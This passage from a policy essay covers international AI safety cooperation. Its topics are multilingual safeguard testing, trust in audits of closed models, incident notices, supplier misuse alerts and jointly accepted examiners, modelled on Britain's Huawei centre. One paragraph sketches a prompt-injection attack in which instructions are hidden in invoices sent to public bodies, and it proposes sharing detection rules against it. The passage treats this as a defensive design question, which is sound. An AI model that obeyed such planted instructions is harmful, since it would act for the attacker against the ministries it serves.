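In 2025 a wider network of institutes tested two models in ten languages, with members supplying their own speakers. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The institutes also found that people had to check the automated grading, because a model that scores answers can misjudge them. This kind of test suits cooperation because an institute with native speakers is likely to be better placed than one in London to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice in Telugu or Swahili. The testers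 also did not depend on a developer's permission, since anyone could download the two models.

Testing an unreleased closed model takes more trust. The developer has to trust the institutes with its secrets, and the institutes have to trust the developer to supply the version it will release. A third country relying on the result also has to trust the institutes, whose governments have commercial interests. CAISI's tasks, for example, include shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" (NIST, 2026). A Brazilian ministry would be sensible to want a second opinion on CAISI's assessment of an American model.

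Britain also has interests of its own, since the department that funded its AI Security Institute set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million in funding. The institute employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who bring knowledge that a government could hardly get elsewhere, but also loyalties to their former employers. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer would be more useful if those countries could see the raw results, repeat some of the tests and publish any disagreement.

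### Incident notices and alerts

Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the compact's four aims is for developers to report incidents quickly. The British institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Australia's experience suggests that a common notice should state when the incident happened, what the agent did, whether the flaw has been repaired and whom to call. The first notice should go out before all the facts are known and be corrected later. This requires the developer to trust the state not to leak an unrepaired flaw or punish an honest early mistake, and the state to trust the developer to look for incidents.

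Suppliers already exchange a different kind of warning, about people who misuse their systems. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic then searched its own service and found an account producing batches of 50 posts made to look like spontaneous support for a Kenyan minister. It removed the account before the posts reached any real audience. Anthropic also shares technical signs of an attack with other companies, such as account names and patterns of behaviour.

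A supplier could send similar alerts to a ministry that runs its own model. Suppose an attacker hides the same instruction in invoices sent to many public bodies. The supplier could send the ministry the attacker's wording and a rule for detecting variations, without sharing any customer's invoice. The ministry could then search its own logs without having to tell the supplier what it finds. Sending only a fingerprint of the instruction would reveal less, but the fingerprint would not match if the attacker changed the wording even slightly.

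The ministry has to trust the supplier that the alert is accurate, because it cannot see the cases it is based on, but it can test a detection rule on old records before letting the rule block anything. The supplier has to remove details that would identify another customer, which is difficult when only two or three organisations could have received the original document. The arrangement also depends on the ministry having kept its logs.

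### Auditors whom both sides accept

A state and a foreign supplier could agree to clear the same examiners to see their secrets. Britain tried something close to this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, engineers with British security clearances examined Huawei's products at a centre in Banbury that the company owned and paid for. A board led by a senior British cybersecurity official later supervised the work.

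The engineers found serious faults, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. They also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in British networks. By 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance about the risks. These results suggest that a supplier can pay for an inspection without controlling the findings if somebody else supervises it. But a decision in a third country undermined the arrangement. In 2020 new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future products, and the government banned the company from 5G networks.

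An AI version would be harder. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a telecoms engineer can read code and trace a fault to a single line. The developer would have to trust foreign officials with access to its most valuable asset, which American export controls might forbid. The state would have to let examiners approved by the supplier read its prompts. Each side would therefore want the right to reject an individual examiner, but neither should be able to reject all of them, or the supplier could avoid an unwelcome audit by never approving anyone.
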